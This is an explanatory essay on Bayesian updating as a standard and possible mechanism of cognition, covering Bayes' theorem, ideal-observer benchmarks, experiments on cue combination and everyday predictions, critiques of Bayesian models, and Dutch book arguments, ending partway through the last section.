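# Bayesian updating as a model of unified cognition and general intelligence

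## What Bayesian updating is, and three claims made for it

Bayesian updating is a rule for changing degrees of belief when evidence arrives. It is named after Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman whose essay on the subject appeared in 1763. Pierre-Simon Laplace developed the idea into a general method and applied it to astronomy, population statistics and the law. Statisticians now use it routinely, and psychologists use it to model how people see, learn words and guess at one another's goals. Some philosophers and AI researchers go further and take it to be the standard that makes any reasoning good, or the mechanism by which a generally intelligent mind works or could work.

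### Degrees of belief

In Bayesian updating, a probability measures how strongly someone believes something, from 0 (utter disbelief) to 1 (certainty). The philosopher Michael Rescorla, writing in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of a coin that lands heads 30% of the time but that Mary thinks is fair. The objective chance of heads is 0.3, and Mary's degree of belief in heads is 0.5. The two numbers don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. Modern Bayesianism, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed independently in the 1920s and 1930s, is mainly about degrees of belief. A Bayesian can therefore assign a probability to the result of next year's election, even though that election will happen only once and so has no long-run frequency.

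Bayesians require Mary's degrees of belief to be *coherent*, meaning that they must satisfy the three axioms of probability. Every probability lies between 0 and 1; a statement true in every possible outcome has probability 1; and if two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. Someone who is 0.7 confident of rain tomorrow and 0.4 confident of no rain is incoherent, because the two numbers must add up to 1.

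A Bayesian reasoner starts with a *hypothesis space*, the set of possibilities among which it divides its belief. The *prior* is the probability of each hypothesis before the reasoner considers a given piece of evidence. The *likelihood* is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true, and the *posterior* is the probability of the hypothesis after the reasoner has considered the evidence. The entry on Bayesian models of cognition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an everyday example. Someone sees grey clouds through the window in summer and considers three hypotheses: a sunny day, rain, or a nearby forest fire. Sunny days are the most common, but grey clouds are unlikely on a sunny day. A fire would explain the clouds about as well as rain would, but fires are rare. Rain has the highest posterior because its prior and likelihood are both reasonably high.

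### Bayes' theorem and a blood test

Bayes' theorem makes that weighing exact. Let H stand for a hypothesis and E for what the reasoner has observed. Then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where the vertical bar means "given". The posterior is on the left, and the likelihood times the prior is on top of the fraction. The term underneath, P(E), is the probability of the evidence overall: work out likelihood times prior for every hypothesis in the space and add up the results.

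The probability of H given E is, by the usual definition, the probability that both are true divided by the probability of E. By the same definition with H and E swapped, the probability that both are true equals P(E | H) × P(H). Substituting that product into the first definition gives the theorem.

Rescorla illustrates Bayesian updating with a medical test. A disease affects 2.5% of the population. The test misses 5% of the people who have the disease and wrongly flags 5% of those who do not. John, who has no other information about his health, tests positive. The prior probability that he is ill is 0.025, and the likelihood of a positive result if he is ill is 0.95. The overall probability of a positive result is 0.95 × 0.025 + 0.05 × 0.975, or 0.0725. John's confidence that he is ill should therefore equal the posterior, (0.95 × 0.025) / 0.0725, which is about 0.33, so he is probably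 healthy.

The result seems less strange when we count people. Among 4,000 people, 100 have the disease, and 95 of them test positive. Of the 3,900 healthy people, 195 also test positive. John is one of the 290 people who test positive, and only 95 of them are ill. Concluding that he is probably ill because the test is fairly accurate would be an example of the base-rate fallacy, which is the mistake of ignoring how rare the disease is.

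Updating can also happen in stages. If John takes a second test whose errors are independent of the first test's, 0.33 becomes his new prior, and a second positive result raises the probability to about 0.90.

### From the theorem to a rule for changing one's mind

Nobody disputes the theorem, which follows from a definition and relates probabilities that a person holds at one time. *Conditionalization*, a chapter for the *Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, stresses that the theorem doesn't settle what John should believe *after* the test. If the result frightens him and his degree of belief that he is ill jumps from 0.025 to 0.95, his new degrees of belief, 0.95 for ill and 0.05 for healthy, still add up to 1. They can be coherent, and he hasn't contradicted any theorem.

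What John has broken is *conditionalization*, the rule that a new degree of belief should equal the old conditional probability given what was learned:

new P(H) = old P(H | E)

Here E has to be everything John learned. If he also noticed a symptom on the way to the clinic, E must include both the symptom and the test result.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into steps that can be followed in the crowd of 4,000. Before the test, John could be any of four kinds of person: ill and positive (95 people), ill and negative (5), healthy and positive (195), or healthy and negative (3,705). After a positive result, he sets the probabilities of the two negative groups to zero. He then scales up the other two probabilities until they sum to 1, keeping their ratio at 95 to 195. He keeps the ratio because the evidence is true in both remaining groups,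 so it alone gives him no reason to shift belief from one to the other.

Conditionalization is attractive because it always turns one coherent set of beliefs into another, and because the order in which two pieces of evidence arrive doesn't affect the final beliefs. But Weisberg, in *Varieties of Bayesianism*, points out that philosophers use the same formula for two different rules. In the first, the old probabilities are whatever the person believed just before the evidence came, while in the second they are what the person *ought* to have believed on the evidence so far. If John walked into the clinic with an unreasonable opinion about how common the disease is, he can follow the first rule exactly and still end up with an unreasonable posterior.

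Philosophers mostly treat conditionalization as a norm, while psychologists often treat it as a hypothesis about what people, or parts of people, do. In the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people tend to neglect base rates, which is evidence against the hypothesis, at least for deliberate judgments of probability. It is not evidence against the norm, which Kahneman and Tversky relied on to call the answers mistakes. Rescorla adds that the hypothesis could fail for a whole person but hold for a subsystem such as vision, whose workings the person cannot inspect.

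### What a system computes and how it does so

Much of the argument about Bayesian minds depends on a distinction made by David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. Marr (1982) held that understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, and used a supermarket cash register as an example.

The top level is the computational level, which covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, returning an item should cancel its price, and the total should stay the same if shoppers reorder the goods or split them into two piles and pay for each. Together, these conditions define addition. The next level is representation and algorithm, where the designer picks a way of writing numbers, such as Arabic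 or binary, and a procedure that suits it, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the physical machinery. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the cash register with quite different hardware, and Marr mentions a computer built out of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that plays unbeatable tic-tac-toe.

The levels constrain one another only loosely. Marr thought the top level mattered most, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, without the aerodynamics needed to make sense of them.

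Bayes' theorem is confusing in this scheme because it fits in two places. It can be a top-level description of the right answer, or a recipe for calculating it: store the prior, work out the likelihood, and multiply. Someone can give the right answer without following the recipe. If a card on the clinic wall reads "positive: 33%; negative: 0.1%", a nurse can use it to give John the Bayesian answer without doing any Bayesian calculation. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, insist that most Bayesian models in psychology belong at the top level, and that comparing people with an optimal solution does not assume that they compute it.

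This differs somewhat from Marr's top level. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis*, observe that Marr wanted to describe the function a system actually computes, if in idealized form, whereas Bayesians describe the function it *should* compute and assume that the system comes close. So if John turns out not to conditionalize, a Bayesian can still say that he should have, whereas the theory that a cash register adds is wrong if the register turns out not to add.

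### Unified cognition and general intelligence

The phrase *unified cognition* comes from the work of Allen Newell, a computer scientist and psychologist. A theory of unified cognition gives one set of mechanisms for all mental tasks. Cognitive science had already collected many regularities and many small theories to go with them when Newell (1992), in *Précis of Unified theories of cognition*, argued that it was time for theories covering the full range of perception, thought and action. He offered a software system called Soar as an example and applied it to tasks including typing, syllogisms, number puzzles, the learning of skills and children's progress on a balance-beam task. A retrospective on the book, also called *Unified Theories of Cognition*, reproduces a passage in which Newell allows for modules and components but holds that "they all mesh together to produce behavior".

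In its older, psychological sense, *general intelligence* is whatever explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. AI researchers have debated the term largely without reference to that work, as *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI* (2026) notes. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) is an exception. It sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and adapts human tests across ten cognitive domains to measure how close an AI system comes. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define general intelligence more broadly, as an agent's ability to use information to achieve diverse goals under various conditions, and *Just aware enough* (2026) adopts their definition. This sense is the most useful for judging Bayesian updating because it isn't tied to human beings and because the conditions can include ones that nobody prepared the agent for.

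Unified cognition is about what is inside a mind rather than what the mind can do, which is general intelligence, so a collection of a thousand special-purpose programs might be generally intelligent without being unified.

### Three claims

The *benchmark claim* is that a Bayesian model is a good standard of comparison for a single, well-defined task. A benchmark, or null model, makes exact predictions, and researchers learn something whether or not behaviour matches them. Even critics tend to accept this claim. The blogger digikar99, in *Some issues with Probabilities and Bayesianism for Unified Models of Cognition*, accepts Bayesian methods as a null theory for a particular task and objects only to using them as a model of unified cognition or general intelligence.

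The *ideal claim* is that all good reasoning is good because, and to the extent that, it approximates Bayesian updating. Richard Ngo's essay *Against strong bayesianism* criticizes this view, also called strong Bayesianism, and cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that Bayesian probability theory will explain both the successes and the failures of whatever approximation a reasoner uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more guarded version held by academic philosophers, who aim to explain a wide range of good intellectual practice with little more than coherence and conditionalization.

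The *mechanism claim* is that a general intelligence is, or could be built as, one system of Bayesian updating.

John's blood test shows how someone can hold each of these claims without the next. Suppose a psychologist gives his numbers to a hundred doctors and scores their answers against 0.33. She needs only the benchmark claim. She can think that Bayes' theorem settles this problem, where every number is supplied, and deny that it explains what was good about the reasoning of whoever first suspected that the disease existed. A philosopher who holds the ideal claim might disagree, and say that the discovery too was good reasoning exactly to the extent that it resembled an update over an enormous range of possibilities. He could still doubt that anyone's brain stores a prior. Experienced doctors might just recall similar patients, and do well because what they recall happens to track the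 posterior. To hold the mechanism claim, he would also have to say that one system of updating handles a doctor's diagnosing, talking, planning and driving, or that an engineer could build a machine that works this way.

Researchers disagree about how many people hold the mechanism claim. Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, separate "theoretical" Bayesians, who think that the mind actually performs or approximates Bayesian computations, from "methodological" ones, who use the models as tools. Griffiths and colleagues suspect that there may be no theoretical Bayesians, if the term means people who think the mind stores priors as distributions and multiplies them by likelihoods for several hypotheses. The mechanism claim is stronger than that view because it also requires unity. A brain with a separate Bayesian routine for each task, each with its own prior, would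 fit that view but not the mechanism claim.

The Bayesian model can extend from the clinic to a whole mind only if four of its parts still work there: the possibilities, the prior, the update rule and the computation. All four are simple in John's case. He has only two hypotheses to consider, takes his prior from public-health figures, updates on a positive or negative result that he can read with certainty, and needs only a few multiplications. Even the sense of smell lacks most of this simplicity. People have about 1,000 olfactory receptors and recognize between 1,000 and 10,000 odours. According to Griffiths and colleagues, exact inference from an arbitrary pattern of receptor activity is already intractable, meaning that, as far as anyone knows, the time it requires grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem.

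## Bayesian models as benchmarks for single tasks

A psychologist can score doctors against 0.33 because the frequency of the disease and the error rates of the test are given. Vision scientists get the same control by choosing what to show, how often to show it and how much noise to add. They can then work out the best possible performance, and they call the calculation that achieves it an *ideal observer*. Researchers developed the idea in the 1950s to study how people detect faint signals, and by the 1990s they were applying it to object recognition, reading and the control of movement.

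### Building an ideal observer

Kersten and Mamassian (2009), in *Ideal Observer Theory*, explain the method with a light switch set to high or low. The observer cannot see the switch and has to guess its setting from one measurement of the light. The measurement fluctuates, so the low setting sometimes gives a brighter reading than the high one.

To find the best possible guesses, a researcher has to specify the prior (how often the switch is high), the likelihood (how probable each reading is under each setting) and the loss (how bad each kind of mistake is). The researcher can then use Bayes' theorem to calculate the posterior for each reading. The ideal observer makes the guess with the lowest expected loss under that posterior, which is the more probable setting if all mistakes are equally bad. When the task is to estimate a number, such as the distance of an object, the best estimate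 also depends on the loss. It is the posterior mean if the loss is proportional to the square of the error, and the posterior median if the loss is proportional to the absolute error.

Suppose the readings average 10 on the low setting and 14 on the high one, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (the typical size of the fluctuations) of 2. If the two settings are equally common and the two mistakes equally bad, the best rule is to guess "high" whenever the reading is above 12. If the switch is high three times out of four, the cutoff drops to about 10.9, because it takes less light to make "high" the better bet. The cutoff also drops to about 10.9 if the settings are equally common but missing a high setting is three times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who sees only the guesses can't tell whether the guesser thinks high settings are more common or thinks missing one is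 worse.

Comparing people with the ideal observer by their error rates is often impractical, because stimuli hard enough to make the ideal observer err occasionally can leave people close to chance. Researchers instead compare how many samples, or how much contrast, each needs to reach the same accuracy. *Efficiency* is the number of samples the ideal observer needs divided by the number the person needs. If the ideal observer needs 10 light readings and a person needs 40, the person's efficiency is 25%. For a picture hidden in random noise, efficiency is the square of the ratio of the contrast the ideal observer needs to the contrast the person needs, so someone who needs twice as much contrast as the ideal observer also has an efficiency of 25%.

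Tjan, Braje and colleagues (1995), in *Human efficiency for recognizing 3-D objects in luminance noise*, asked people to identify a wedge, a cone, a cylinder or a pyramid in pictures covered with random speckle. They showed each object from eight viewpoints, as a shaded object, a line drawing or a silhouette. People's efficiency was only 3–8%, which means that they needed roughly three and a half to six times as much contrast as the ideal observer to perform equally well. The pictures contained far more usable information than people got out of them, so the main limits on their performance had to be internal. Without the ideal observer for comparison, the speckle alone could have explained the results.

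Efficiency can also be surprisingly high. In the early 1960s, Horace Barlow built on experiments from the 1940s to show that people distinguish dim lights at night very efficiently. This ruled out any theory in which the retina must absorb more than a few photons before it can respond.

### Combining two noisy cues

Many perceptual tasks supply more than one source of information. Suppose a person judges the height of a ridge by sight and by touch. Each sense is right on average, but sight has a standard deviation of 1 mm and touch has one of 2 mm. Their variances, the squares of those numbers, are 1 and 4. Give sight a weight of w and touch a weight of 1 − w. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the weighted average is

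w² × 1 + (1 − w)² × 4

Splitting the weight equally gives 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, which is worse than relying on sight alone. The expression is smallest when w is 0.8, where it equals 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8. The combined estimate is therefore better than either sense alone, even though touch is much less reliable than sight. If the ridge looks 56 mm high and feels 51 mm high, the best estimate is 0.8 × 56 + 0.2 × 51 = 55 mm.

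Bayes' theorem gives the same result. If every height is equally probable beforehand, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood from sight times the likelihood from touch. Multiplying two bell curves produces a narrower one, and the reciprocals of their variances add to give the reciprocal of the new variance. Here 1/1 + 1/4 = 1.25, so the new variance is 1/1.25 = 0.8. In general, each cue should get a weight proportional to one over its variance.

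Vision scientists tested this rule with a virtual ridge about 55 mm high. Participants saw it in a mirror and felt it through force-feedback devices on the thumb and index finger. This setup let the experimenters make the ridge look several millimetres taller or shorter than it felt, and add visual noise to the picture. They first tested each sense alone. By touch, people could reliably detect a height difference of about 8.5%. By sight, they needed a difference of about 4% when the picture was clear and 20% when it was noisiest. Putting the squares of these thresholds into the formula gives sight a weight of about 0.82 for the clear picture and 0.15 for the noisiest.

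The experimenters then let people use both senses. As the visual noise increased, people's judgements moved from the height they saw towards the height they felt, by about as much as the formula predicted. Their sensitivity with both senses was also close to the prediction. This is strong evidence because every number in the prediction came from trials with only one sense, leaving nothing to adjust. The noise level also changed unpredictably from trial to trial, so people must have set the weights within the one second they saw each ridge.

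The brain could give each sense the right influence without calculating variances or weights. For example, some neurons might respond most to a particular seen height and others to a particular felt height. A clear signal would produce a narrow peak of activity across the neurons, and a noisy signal would produce a broad one. Multiplying the two patterns of activity would then automatically give the noisier sense less influence.

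The rule also has limits. Sight and touch never disagreed by more than about 11% in this experiment, and people might ignore one of them if the conflict were larger. In some tasks, people fail to combine cues optimally for reasons other than conflict. In *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements*, thirty participants judged weight from familiar visual and tactile cues. On average, they were more precise with both cues than with the better one alone, but significantly less precise than the formula predicted. Six did better with a single cue, perhaps because of measurement noise or because they don't combine the cues as others do.

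### Predicting a film's earnings

Judging a ridge is quick and automatic, so success on that task did not rebut Kahneman and Tversky's evidence about deliberate judgement. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) applied the Bayesian benchmark to deliberate judgements. They gave 350 undergraduates short questions about everyday quantities and asked for intuitions rather than calculations. The questions included how much a film will take in total if it has taken $10 million so far, how long a poem is if a friend's favourite line is line 5, and how long an 18-year-old man will live. Each student answered five questions on different topics, each with one of five possible starting numbers.

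Griffiths and Tenenbaum took the prior for the Bayesian prediction from public records, including the grosses of 5,302 films, the lengths of 1,000 poems and the baking times of 619 cakes. For the likelihood, they assumed that the question was equally likely to be asked at any point between the beginning and end of the film, poem or life. They used the posterior median as the best guess.

Film earnings roughly follow a *power law*, in which most films make little and a few make enormous amounts. Let T be a film's total earnings and t its earnings so far. The prior probability of T is proportional to 1/T^g, where a larger exponent g makes blockbusters rarer. The likelihood of observing the film at t is 1/T if T is at least t, and zero otherwise. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives a posterior proportional to 1/T^(g+1) for every T of at least t.

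The probability that the total will exceed some amount m is the area under this curve beyond m, divided by the area beyond t. The area beyond any point x is proportional to 1/x^g, so

P(T > m | t) = (t/m)^g

The median is the value of m that makes this probability one half. Solving for it gives

m = 2^(1/g) × t

The best guess is always the same multiple of what the film has earned so far. The power law that best fits real films has an exponent of about 1.7, which gives a multiple of about 1.5. A film that has earned $40 million should finish at about $60 million, and one that has earned $6 million at about $9 million.

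Multiplying by 1.5 would give absurd predictions of life spans. Griffiths and Tenenbaum point out that nobody expects a 10-year-old girl to die at 15 or her 75-year-old grandfather to reach 112. Excluding infant deaths, life spans roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of about 75 years and a standard deviation of about 16. The best guess is therefore that a man of 18 or 39 will live to about 75, and that an old man will live a little past his present age. The lengths of US House members' careers and pharaohs' reigns follow a skewed curve called an Erlang distribution, so the best guess for their total length is the time served so far plus a fixed number of years.

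People's answers followed these different shapes. Griffiths and Tenenbaum plotted the median answers and reported that they were indistinguishable from the Bayesian predictions for life spans, film earnings, film running times, poem lengths and House careers, though they gave no statistical test of the match. The answers for cakes were also close, even though baking times follow an irregular distribution with no simple formula. The students evidently knew something about the quantities and used that knowledge roughly correctly. People who ignored base rates or applied one rule to everything would not have produced these curves.

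The remaining questions gave less clear results. When asked how long a marriage would last, 52% of students said forever, which left no usable median, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum dropped the topic. Answers about pharaohs' reigns had the right shape but were too high. The researchers asked 35 other students how long a typical pharaoh reigned, and the median reply was 30 years, far longer than the true figure. A prior based on that belief fitted the original answers well. It adds about 12 years to the length of a reign so far, while the historical prior adds about 6.5. The students seem to have reasoned sensibly from a false belief about Egypt, which may have come from thinking of modern monarchs.

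### Two memories or a whole distribution?

All of these results are medians across a few dozen people. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, a reply that borrowed the original paper's title, Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) argued that the students' combined answers might reflect the distribution of film earnings even if no single student knew it. They cited a 1906 livestock show where visitors guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198, although few individual guesses can have been that close.

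The alternative proposed by Mozer and colleagues requires each person to know very little. A student who hears about a film that has earned $40 million remembers the totals of two films, ignores any below $40 million, and answers with the smaller of those that remain. If neither total is high enough, the student guesses 30% above the number in the question. Mozer and colleagues simulated the experiment with such students and compared the median answers with the real ones. The simulation fitted the real answers better than the Bayesian model did on six of the eight topics.

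The two-memory model did worse on pharaohs and life spans. When asked how long a 96-year-old would live, most simulated students remembered nobody older, so they guessed 30% above the age in the question, or 124.8. Lowering the 30% to 3% fixed this, but the change gives the simulated students knowledge about life spans that the two memories were supposed to replace. Still, the original experiment could not rule out the model, because each real student had answered only one question on each topic.

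To separate the two accounts, Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009, *The Wisdom of Individuals*) asked 35 people to each make 20 predictions about each of eight quantities. (Griffiths is one of the researchers whose earlier work was being challenged.) The first question about each quantity used a preset number. After that, a computer picked a random number between zero and the participant's last answer and used it in the next question. Researchers call this *iterated learning* because the output of one round supplies the input of the next.

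A person whose only relevant memories are of two relatives who died at 70 and 89 will say 89 when asked how long a man of 83 will live. The next question gives an age chosen at random between 0 and 89, and if it is 40, she says 70. Every later age is then at most 70, so she keeps saying 70. A person who has a whole distribution in mind, and answers by drawing a life span at random from the posterior, will keep giving varied answers. Over many rounds, these answers will have the same distribution as that person's prior, so the experiment reveals the prior. This happens because, if a life span is drawn from the prior and an age is chosen at random from within that life, a new life span drawn from the posterior for that age also follows the prior.

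People's answers still varied with the question in the last ten rounds, when almost everyone relying on two memories should have been repeating a single answer. On average, each extra million dollars in a film question raised the answer by $0.86 million, and each extra line in a poem question raised it by 0.65 lines. The overall distribution of answers matched the Bayesian predictions better than those of the two-memory account for four of the six topics the researchers could check. The two-memory account did slightly better for poems and life spans.

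This is good evidence against two fixed memories, but weaker evidence for the Bayesian model. The film rule predicts that an extra million in the question should add about 1.5 million to the answer, well above the 0.86 million that Lewandowsky and colleagues observed. They also acknowledge that they inferred a person's prior and her way of choosing an answer from the same predictions, so they could not observe the two separately. Their Bayesian participant also differs from the one in the 2006 experiment, because she draws an answer at random from the posterior instead of giving the median every time, which is the best policy for keeping errors small.

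A modified version of Mozer and colleagues' idea also remains possible. If people remember many films and retrieve a new handful for each question, favouring those with smaller totals in the right proportion, their answers will look just like draws from the posterior. Lewandowsky and colleagues accept that their experiment could not distinguish such people from full Bayesians. So individuals seem to know a good deal about everyday quantities, but they may only ever consult a few examples at a time.

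### How people can be both optimal and inefficient

The results so far seem to conflict about how well people perform. People are very inefficient at recognizing a speckled pyramid, but can be close to perfect at combining sight and touch. This is partly because the benchmarks start from different information. Tjan and colleagues gave their ideal observer every dot in the picture. The ridge experimenters measured how noisy each human sense was, treated that noise as given, and tested only whether people combined the two senses in the best way. Someone could lose 95% of the information in a picture and still make perfect use of the remaining 5%.

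A decision rule can be optimal even when perception is poor. *Deciphering human decision rules in motion discrimination* describes an experiment in which van den Berg and colleagues showed people groups of tilted ellipses and asked whether all the tilts were the same. The optimal rule compares the posterior probability that all the ellipses share one tilt with the probability that they differ. It described people's answers better than a simpler rule that uses only the differences between pairs, even though the simpler rule sounds more like something a person would do.

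Other tasks give the opposite result. Yeon and Rahnev (2020), in *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, suspected that the usual laboratory choice between two options hides some human limitations. They ran four experiments with more than two options and used computational models to infer what information people used to decide. In all four, people lost most of the information in their sensory representation before reaching a decision. Most choices outside the laboratory involve more than two options, so this seriously limits how far anyone can generalize from the successes.

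A Bayesian model can match people's judgments on one task and fail on another that depends on the same knowledge. People are good at judging whether a tower of blocks will fall over, and a model that combines correct Newtonian physics with some uncertainty about where the blocks are predicts their answers closely. But many adults misjudge which way a balance beam will tip, because they count the weights on each side and forget to consider how far the weights are from the middle. The same model predicts almost no errors on this task, since the physics is the same and the beam is easy to see. A researcher who tested only towers could easily conclude that people reason with Newton's laws.

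### When a Bayesian model can be wrong

Bowers and Davis, who distinguished theoretical from methodological Bayesians, also argued, as *The Bayesian boom* (Hahn, 2014) summarizes it, that modellers have so much freedom to choose priors, likelihoods and loss functions that they can make almost any behaviour look optimal. They called the results "just-so stories", after tales such as how the leopard got its spots.

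In the light switch example, suppose a researcher assumes that both settings are equally common and both mistakes equally bad, and then finds a participant who says "high" whenever the reading is above 10.9. That looks like an error, but the researcher can suggest that the participant expected the switch to be high three times out of four, or that she thought missing a high setting was the worse mistake. Either assumption would make her behaviour optimal. If the researcher is willing to revise the assumptions every time, no pattern of guesses could count against the claim that people are optimal.

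The claim becomes testable when the prior, likelihood and loss function are set independently of the behaviour being tested. In the ridge experiment, trials with one sense determined the model's weights for trials with two. In the 1960s, psychologists drew coloured poker chips from bags with known mixtures and asked people to update their judgement of which bag the chips came from. Hahn gives a more recent example, in which participants judged where the police would find a body, given reports from witnesses who were not fully reliable. The task stated the prior probabilities, so the model had no free parameters and could have been wrong.

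The film experiment only partly meets this standard. Its priors came from records, but its likelihood was a doubtful assumption. Films earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* took $158 million of its $533 million total in its first three days. If someone asks about a film at a random moment in its run, the film has probably already earned most of what it will ever earn. People who gave the "optimal" answer of $60 million for a film that had reached $40 million would then have been overestimating.

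The poems have a similar problem, because favourite lines are not spread evenly through a poem. In one online collection they were mostly first or last lines, and last lines were about twice as common as first ones. The plots of total length also made the match look better than it was, because people can predict that a poem with a line 32 has at least 32 lines without knowing anything about poetry. When only the remaining lines are plotted, which is what people actually have to predict, there is a visible gap between their answers and the model. Iterated learning avoids some of these problems because the computer did choose each number uniformly, although the participants had no obvious way of knowing that it would.

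Modelers can also adjust the rule that turns a posterior into an answer. In one example, a speaker wants to pick out a blue circle from three objects. One of the other two is also blue, but neither is a circle, so she would do best to say "circle" every time. In one model of how listeners interpret such words, though, they expect her to say "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third. This model fits people's bets about what speakers mean very closely, but the fit becomes poor if its rule is replaced with the optimal one. A good fit to a Bayesian model is therefore not always a sign that people are doing the best thing.

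Modellers can also preserve the claim that people reason optimally by reinterpreting the question people are answering. In one reasoning test, people see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and choose which to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The cards that could expose a violation are the vowel and the odd number, but many people choose the vowel and the even number. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that this is close to the best way to gather information if people treat the rule as a claim about the everyday world, under some simple assumptions about that world. Critics answer that people would still be making a mistake, because they would have misunderstood what the experimenter asked. Hahn defends the work because it produced exact numerical predictions in a field that had mostly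 collected qualitative effects, and proponents of rival theories then had to do the same.

Griffiths and colleagues agree with Bowers and Davis that anyone who claims that people are optimal needs strong constraints on the model's assumptions, and they offer the measured priors in the film experiment as an example. But they say that such claims are rare, and they assign zero probability to the hypothesis that people are optimal in general. They also distinguish a model, which makes assumptions about one phenomenon and can fail a test, from a framework, which is a set of tools for making models. No experiment could refute the Bayesian framework, just as none could directly refute the germ theory of disease or evolution by natural selection. Scientists drop a framework when its models need constant patching and stop producing correct new predictions.

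They add that Bayesian models are no more flexible than their rivals. A Bayesian has to state the prior explicitly, while other modellers make equivalent choices with less comment. For instance, people recognize common words faster than rare ones, and neural-network models of reading usually capture this by using the logarithm of a word's frequency, which their designers chose because it fits the data. A Bayesian model of reading can instead treat a word's frequency as its prior probability, which gives a reason for the effect.

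This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that the problem is peculiar to Bayesians. It doesn't help with a particular model whose prior was chosen to fit the results, however openly the modeller wrote it down. Here Hahn makes a useful distinction between a flexible model and a vague one. John Anderson's model of how people sort objects into categories is flexible. If someone has already sorted n objects, the prior probability that the next one will start a new category is

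(1 − c) / ((1 − c) + c × n)

where c is a number that the modeller can adjust. After ten objects, this probability is 1 in 11 if c is 0.5, and almost one half if c is 0.1. The model's behaviour changes a great deal with c, but for any given c it makes definite predictions. Researchers have compared those predictions with human sorting and with other models, and some of the other models did better. Nobody concluded that people sort objects irrationally, because there are many reasonable purposes for which one might sort them, and Anderson's model assumes only one.

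### What a failed benchmark can teach

A Bayesian model's fit to people's behavior can thus mean two different things, depending on how researchers use the model. The psychologist Sean Tauber and colleagues have urged researchers to distinguish *optimal* from *descriptive* uses of these models. An optimal model gives the best answer to a problem, and researchers use it to judge how well people do. A descriptive model expresses a theory about what people assume and how they combine those assumptions with evidence. The theory can be good even if people's assumptions are false.

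Griffiths and Tenenbaum used both measured and inferred priors in one experiment. For life spans, they took the prior from real-world data and found that people's answers matched the resulting predictions, which indicates how well people know the world. They had no agreed distribution for how long a caller would stay on hold, so they inferred the prior from people's answers. The best fit was a power law with an exponent of 2.43. By the rule for films, someone with this prior expects a call that has already lasted three minutes to last four in all. This prior describes what the students seem to believe about telephone queues, but it cannot be evidence that they are right. The case of the pharaohs falls somewhere in between. The revised prior also described the students' beliefs, but it came from a separate group's answers to a separate question, so the new prediction could have failed.

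A mismatch between a descriptive model and people's behaviour is a reason to revise the model, but a mismatch with an optimal model is often the most informative part of the experiment. Kersten and Mamassian describe how researchers have divided people's inefficiency at detecting patterns into two parts, which a percentage of correct answers could not separate. Some of it comes from ignoring parts of the picture, and some from behaving as if the picture were noisier than it is.

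Researchers can also deliberately limit the ideal observer. For example, they might blur its image as much as the human eye does and then calculate the best performance still possible. If a person's efficiency is 5% against the original ideal observer and 20% against the blurred one, the blur explains a large part of the shortfall. They can then add another known limitation. Each step measures how much that limitation lowers performance, even if people fall far short of the original benchmark.

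The benchmark must be exactly right for the task. Tjan and colleagues could calculate one because they knew that every picture showed a wedge, a cone, a cylinder or a pyramid, and they had added the speckle themselves. Someone looking around an ordinary room has no such list of possible objects. Kersten and Mamassian warn that for natural scenes, just checking that the prior matches the real world can be a significant problem.

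## From single tasks to all of thinking: the arguments for the general claim

Experimenters can set up a single task but not the whole of a person's thinking, so success on single tasks cannot by itself establish the ideal claim or the mechanism claim. The usual argument for the ideal claim is that coherence theorems apply to degrees of belief on any subject. The usual argument for the mechanism claim is that Bayesian models already fit many different abilities.

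### A bet that loses whoever wins

Suppose that one of two candidates must win an election, and that Ana gives the first a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.5. Suppose also that she treats these as fair prices, so she will pay or accept 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the first candidate wins, and 50 cents for a similar ticket on the second. A bookmaker sells her both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one pays out, so she loses 10 cents whoever wins.

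A set of bets like this is a *Dutch book*. If Ana's probabilities were 0.6 and 0.3, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from her for 90 cents and collect $1. He is certain to profit unless her two numbers add up to 1. De Finetti proved that anyone whose prices break the axioms of probability is open to a Dutch book, and later proofs showed that anyone whose prices obey them is not.

To turn this theorem into a rule about belief, a Bayesian has to assume that degrees of belief fix fair prices, that someone who accepts each bet separately should accept them all together, and that a willingness to lose for certain is a fault in the beliefs. Norton's *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory* describes several ways to resist. Ana may dislike betting, or there may be no price at which she would take either side. She could also notice that the two tickets cost more than they can pay and refuse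 to buy both, without changing her mind about the election. The philosopher Alan Hájek has pointed out that a bookmaker could instead buy both tickets from her for $1.10, leaving her 10 cents ahead whoever wins. This certain gain should seemingly count in favour of her incoherent beliefs if a certain loss counts against them.

Ramsey's version of the argument avoids this last objection, because he thought the real fault was inconsistency. Together, the two tickets guarantee a dollar. Ana values that dollar at $1.10 when it comes as two tickets and at $1 when it comes as a banknote, which is inconsistent even if no bookmaker ever exploits her. But this version still depends on the assumption that her beliefs determine her prices.

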